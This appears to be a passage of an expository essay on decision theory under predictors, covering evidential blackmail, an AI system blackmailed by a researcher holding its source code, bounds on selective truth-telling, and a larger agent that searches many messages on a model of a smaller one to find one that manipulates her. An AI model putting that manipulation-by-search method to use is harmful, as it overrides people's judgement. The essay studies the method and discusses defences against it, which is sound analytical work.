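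If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. Suppose instead that he is someone who pays. If he sees red twice, the second flash is no evidence and the chance of torture is 90%. If he sees green and then red, the two flashes cancel out and the chance is 50%. He doesn't know which round he is in, so his credence is between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent who dreads torture enough will pay the dollar for that lower credence, although the coin has already landed, while CDT and FDT agents won't pay.

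Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that some philosophers would reject this calculation. On a view called the Relevance Limiting Thesis, seeing red now tells John only that he sees red at least once, so paying wouldn't lower his credence in torture. They also report Arif Ahmed's reply that a real ostrich would manipulate its beliefs directly, for example with a pill that made everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend such pills. Ahmed's reply fits the homeowner, who isn't hiding from the truth because she learns as much about her house as a refuser does, though she is still $990 poorer on average.

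Defenders of EDT usually answer the smoking case by saying that the agent notices her craving for a cigarette before she decides. The craving is already evidence that she probably has the lesion, so smoking would give her no further evidence of it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this answer fails here. Even a homeowner who knows herself perfectly still pays, because the letter links the termites to the payment itself, not to an earlier feeling.

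Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, offers another defence. If the predictor foresees the homeowner's choice by simulating her, the simulated homeowner can't know that she is simulated, or the simulation would be useless. A homeowner who reads the letter should therefore allow that she may be in the simulation, where she sees the letter whether or not the real house has termites. This makes her reasoning "more updateless", that is, closer to how she would have reasoned before the letter came. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the same idea to both EDT and CDT.

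Whether this stops her from paying depends on how she takes the simulation into account. Suppose that there is one simulation and that she cares only about the real owner's money. She could reason in either of two ways:

- **Ignoring the number of readers.** Someone reads the letter, in the simulation if nowhere else, whether or not there are termites. Her credence in termites therefore stays at 1%. Paying has an expected loss of $10,990 and refusing $10,000, so she refuses.
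- **Counting the readers.** A possibility in which two people read the letter gets twice the weight of one in which only one does. If she pays, there are two readers when the house is sound and one when it isn't, so her credence in termites is 0.01/(0.01 + 2 × 0.99), or about 0.5%. If she refuses, it is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.99), or about 2%. The expected losses are about $6,000 and $19,800, so she pays.

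With twenty or more simulations, she would refuse even if she counted readers. The defence therefore works for only some EDT agents.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* would reject this as a reason not to count readers, because it treats which rule for belief makes sense as a separate question from how well EDT agents do when they follow it. It also denies that a loss matters just because the agent would have foreseen it from an earlier standpoint she never occupied. A homeowner who first hears of such predictors by opening the letter was never in a position to prefer refusing. The essay does allow that she should now change herself so that she would refuse in future cases, but this doesn't protect her from the letter she has already opened.

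A commenter on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem* argues that blackmail is an attack, and that followers of any theory will lose to attackers who single them out. But the termite predictor responds only to whether an agent would pay, so an EDT agent who refused would be as safe as anyone else.

### Blackmailers who write only to people who pay

An ordinary blackmailer causes the harm himself, so a victim's policy can affect whether it happens. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy AI system and can predict its choices perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, the system has a day to stop it by paying him $100 million. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

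| The system's policy | What the researcher does | What the system loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the virus is out | releases it | $100 million |
| Refuse if the virus is out | leaves it alone | nothing |

Once the virus is out, a CDT system pays because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. An EDT system also pays, because it has already observed the virus. The researcher foresees that either system will pay, so he releases the virus. He never releases it against an FDT system, because he foresees that it would refuse. Refusing therefore prevents the harm, unlike in the termite case, where a homeowner who refuses has termites as often as anyone else.

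Schwarz finds this advice insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a man who would be ruined if his indiscretion became public, and who can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but this man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. Schwarz adds that FDT here assesses refusal by looking at situations in which there is no demand to refuse. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

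How much they disagree depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose the researcher misjudges a system with probability e, whatever its policy. A system that refuses then loses $150 million × e on average, and one that pays loses $100 million × (1 − e). Refusing is better if e is below 40%. In Schwarz's example, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is better only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in a million. An FDT agent would pay the dollar to any less accurate blackmailer. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable, so the disagreement remains, but it applies to a much rarer kind of blackmailer than his example might suggest.

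As with Kavka's prize, pride can have the same effect under CDT. Schwarz points out that a blackmailer has nothing to gain from someone who would rather be ruined than submit.

A CDT system that could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained its code would become one that refuses to pay. Soares and Fallenstein therefore consider a researcher who already has a copy of the original code. The system can still rewrite itself before he decides, and he uses the copy to predict whether it will. According to CDT, what the system does now has no effect on what the copy does. If the system expects the copy to leave itself unchanged, it expects the researcher to release the virus, so it prefers to remain able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would then give up $49 million to avoid becoming a system that refuses. The FDT system treats the copy's choice and its own as the same choice,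 so it rewrites itself to refuse, and the researcher leaves it alone.

### A limit on selective truth-telling

Some predictors may only want an agent to believe something. If they can't lie, they can still choose which truths to tell her. How well this works depends on whether she knows their rule for choosing.

Suppose that she does. Let p be her credence in some proposition A before she hears anything, and let P(m) be the probability that she receives message m, counting silence as a message. By the laws of probability,

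the sum over all messages of P(m) × P(A given m) = p.

Her credences after the message therefore average back to her credence before it. If some messages make her more confident of A, others have to make her less confident. This limits how often a predictor can make her very confident:

1. Let q be the probability that she gets a message that leaves her with a credence of at least c in A.
2. Those messages contribute at least q × c to the average.
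3. The other messages can't contribute less than 0.
4. So q × c is at most p, and q is at most p/c.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts anyone she thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He must report his findings truthfully, but he can choose how to investigate, and the judge knows what he chose.

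The judge convicts nobody if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and 30% of defendants if he always uncovers the truth. He does best with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants. The judge is exactly 50% confident that each of these 60 is guilty, so she convicts them. He can't get more than 60% convicted, because she convicts only when she is at least 50% confident, and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. She knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. Her credences are all accurate, but he gets twice as many convictions as he would by always uncovering the truth.

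The same reasoning limits how often a predictor can make an agent confidently wrong. When her credence in A is c, A is false with probability 1 − c, so the probability that she is at least c confident in A and A is false is at most p(1 − c)/c. If p is 50%, a predictor can make her 90% confident of something false at most 5.6% of the time, and it can never make her certain of it. The termite letter raises the undecided homeowner's credence that she will pay from 50% to 99%, and it reaches her half the time, close to the maximum of 50.5%. She gets the letter and then refuses to pay in only about one case in 200.

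The bound does not protect someone who is mistaken about the rule. Suppose the judge thinks that a laboratory test incriminates every guilty person and 1% of innocent ones. An incriminating result then raises her credence in guilt from 30% to about 98%, but she expects most tests to clear the defendant, so she expects her credences to average 30%. If the prosecutor has secretly arranged for the test to incriminate everyone, she will be about 98% sure of each of the 100 defendants' guilt, although 70 are innocent. She might become suspicious after a few trials, but someone who receives a single letter has no chance to notice a pattern.

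The bound also doesn't limit a predictor when the event depends on how the agent responds to the message. Suppose the complier at the fork, who goes whichever way the predictor announces, would have a 30% chance of going left without an announcement. By always announcing "left", the predictor can make her certain every time that she will go left, and she will be right. If the bound applied with p = 0.3, this could happen at most 30% of the time. It doesn't apply because the announcement changes how likely she is to go left. Had she known in advance what the predictor would announce, she would have been certain from the start, and her average later credence would have equaled her initial one.

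### A genie that makes copies

A predictor can also choose how many people are in the agent's position. *The Unexpected Clanging* recommends its monkey puzzle as an aid to thinking about the Evil Genie, another case in which the agent seems bound to lose. In one version, a genie offers a woman who cares only about herself either a perfect life or a pelting with rotten eggs. He has foreseen which she will ask for. If it is the perfect life, he has made 999 copies of her. Each copy has her memories and seems to face the same choice, but will have a wretched life whatever she asks for. If it is the eggs, he has made no copies.

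If she asks for the eggs, she can infer that there are no copies and that she is the original, so she regrets not asking for a perfect life. If she asks for the perfect life, she can infer that 1,000 people have made the same wish, that only one of them will get it, and that she is almost certainly a copy.

Suppose that a perfect life is worth 1,000, a wretched one −1,000 and the pelting −10. For an EDT agent, asking for the perfect life has an expected value of 0.001 × 1,000 − 0.999 × 1,000 = −998, and asking for the eggs has a value of −10, so she asks for the eggs. A CDT agent asks for the perfect life, because she gets it if she is the original, and her wish makes no difference if she is a copy.

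For an FDT agent, the answer depends on whom she is choosing for. If she wants the best for whichever of the 1,000 she turns out to be, she asks for the eggs. If she wants the best for the original alone, she asks for the perfect life, because the copies' misery doesn't affect the original. Selfishness doesn't determine her choice, because a selfish person who doesn't know which of them she is doesn't know whose interests are hers. She can easily foresee her wish, but the genie has made her belief about who she is depend on it.

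The puzzle doesn't need copies or a genie. Suppose experimenters put ten selfish people to sleep, wake one at random and offer her two buttons. The first gives her a mild electric shock and ends the experiment. The second gives her a chocolate bar and wakes the other nine, who face the same two buttons in separate rooms. For those nine, the first button does nothing and the second gives a shock. All ten people know these rules, but none of them can tell whether she was the first to wake.

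If everyone would press the first button, one person gets a shock. If everyone would press the second, one gets chocolate and nine get shocks. The first policy is better for someone who doesn't yet know whether she will be chosen. But if she knows that everyone would follow it, she also knows on waking that she was the first. She then has a reason to break the policy, because she could get the chocolate instead of the shock by pressing the second button.

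### Searching for the message that works

A predictor that doesn't know what would influence an agent can find out by trial and error if its model of her is good enough. *Diagonalization* (Habryka, November 2025) describes a larger agent that can predict, with little compute, everything a smaller one will do, including how she will react to its attempts to predict her. The larger agent can then treat her like any other part of its surroundings and choose whichever action leads her to do what it wants. It can try every possible input on its model of her if there are few, or start with one and improve it in small steps if there are many.

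Suppose each letter independently has a 1% chance of persuading the agent to go left. A predictor that can choose among 500 letters has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. It tests them all on its model of the agent and sends her only one that works.

Habryka breaks the method into three tasks and matches a defence to each. The larger agent has to learn how the smaller one works, so the smaller agent can try to remove it from her surroundings before it learns much. It has to run its model to predict her, so she can behave erratically so that each prediction takes more runs. It also has to find an input that reliably produces the act it wants, so she can blind herself to the channels it controls. If it could reach her with ten letters instead of 500, its chance of success would fall to about 10%. Against an opponent that has already predicted everything, Habryka thinks her best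 option is the act with the least bad worst case.

He concedes that the model is messy. It includes only the two opponents, so it leaves out independent auditors and networks of trust, which are often more useful. It also doesn't help her work out the truth for herself once she has shut the adversary out.

One commenter counts five defences instead of three. The agent can block incoming information, hide information about herself, take away the adversary's control over things she cares about (such as a joint bank account), retaliate, or randomise. The commenter also thinks that erratic behaviour is bad advice against an opponent with a complete model of her, because her erratic act will be the one it wanted. In the commenter's view, she should instead limit what she ever does, by sticking to a protocol or doing nothing, so that the predictor has fewer acts to choose from. Habryka accepts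 the distinction. It fits the Damascus case, where a coin was worth buying only if Death couldn't foresee the result.

Another commenter doubts that agents can be ranked by size. A program in one language can print a program in another that prints the first, and neither contains the other in any useful sense. Two agents can likewise reason about each other. As an alternative to blinding, this commenter suggests that the agent look at what the adversary shows her but keep it apart from the rest of her thinking, so that it affects only the conclusions she means it to affect. The commenter also objects to using "diagonalization" for what a predictor does to an agent, because the word properly describes what the defier at the fork does to a predictor.

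The protection from the bound on selective truth-telling doesn't extend to the smaller agent. If she knows that the predictor picked its letter out of 500 because it would persuade her, she should find it less persuasive. But to know how much less, she would have to work out which letter the predictor would have sent if the facts had been different, and only the larger agent can do that kind of computation.

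### Deciding before the message arrives

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant write that predictors can choose an agent's acts by choosing what information to share with her, as with the complier at the fork. They add that the agent chooses her pattern of responses to that information, so she can choose one that suits her.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, develops this answer. An updateless agent does whatever would have seemed wisest before it learned anything about its situation. The version of FDT that selects policies works in much the same way. Before any letter comes, the homeowner can see that refusers lose less on average, so she refuses when it arrives. The AI system refuses to pay the researcher for the same reason. Soares and Fallenstein compare such an agent to one that can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's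 prediction.

An updateless agent can also keep secrets. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability x that the card is high, and Alice loses x² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. If she hides it, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents. But Bob is good at reasoning about her, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high.

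| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Bob's probability averages 50% under both policies, as it must if he knows her rule. Alice does better when it stays at 50%, because her loss grows with the square of that probability. To protect herself when she draws a high card, she has to hide the low ones too, which costs her 25 cents each time.

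An agent who updates on what she sees may have to pay to stay ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will tell the agent what is in the opaque box unless she gives them $1. An EDT agent pays because, if she knew the contents, she would take both boxes, as she does when they are transparent, and so the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty. An updateless agent doesn't need to pay, because she will take only the opaque box whatever the experimenters tell her.

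Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent that selects a policy but evaluates policies causally would still pay the researcher who has a copy of its original code, because it thinks its policy can't affect what the copy does. To avoid paying, the agent also has to treat the copy's choice as its own, as FDT agents do.

A more serious limitation, according to Demski and Garrabrant, is that an updateless agent's earlier self has to foresee every situation she might face. An idealised agent could start with a list of all the possibilities, but a real agent keeps thinking of new ones, and her earlier self didn't know enough to make every decision in advance. She may have decided how to respond to letters about termites and threats to release a virus, but a predictor that searches thousands of possible messages can look for one her policy doesn't cover.
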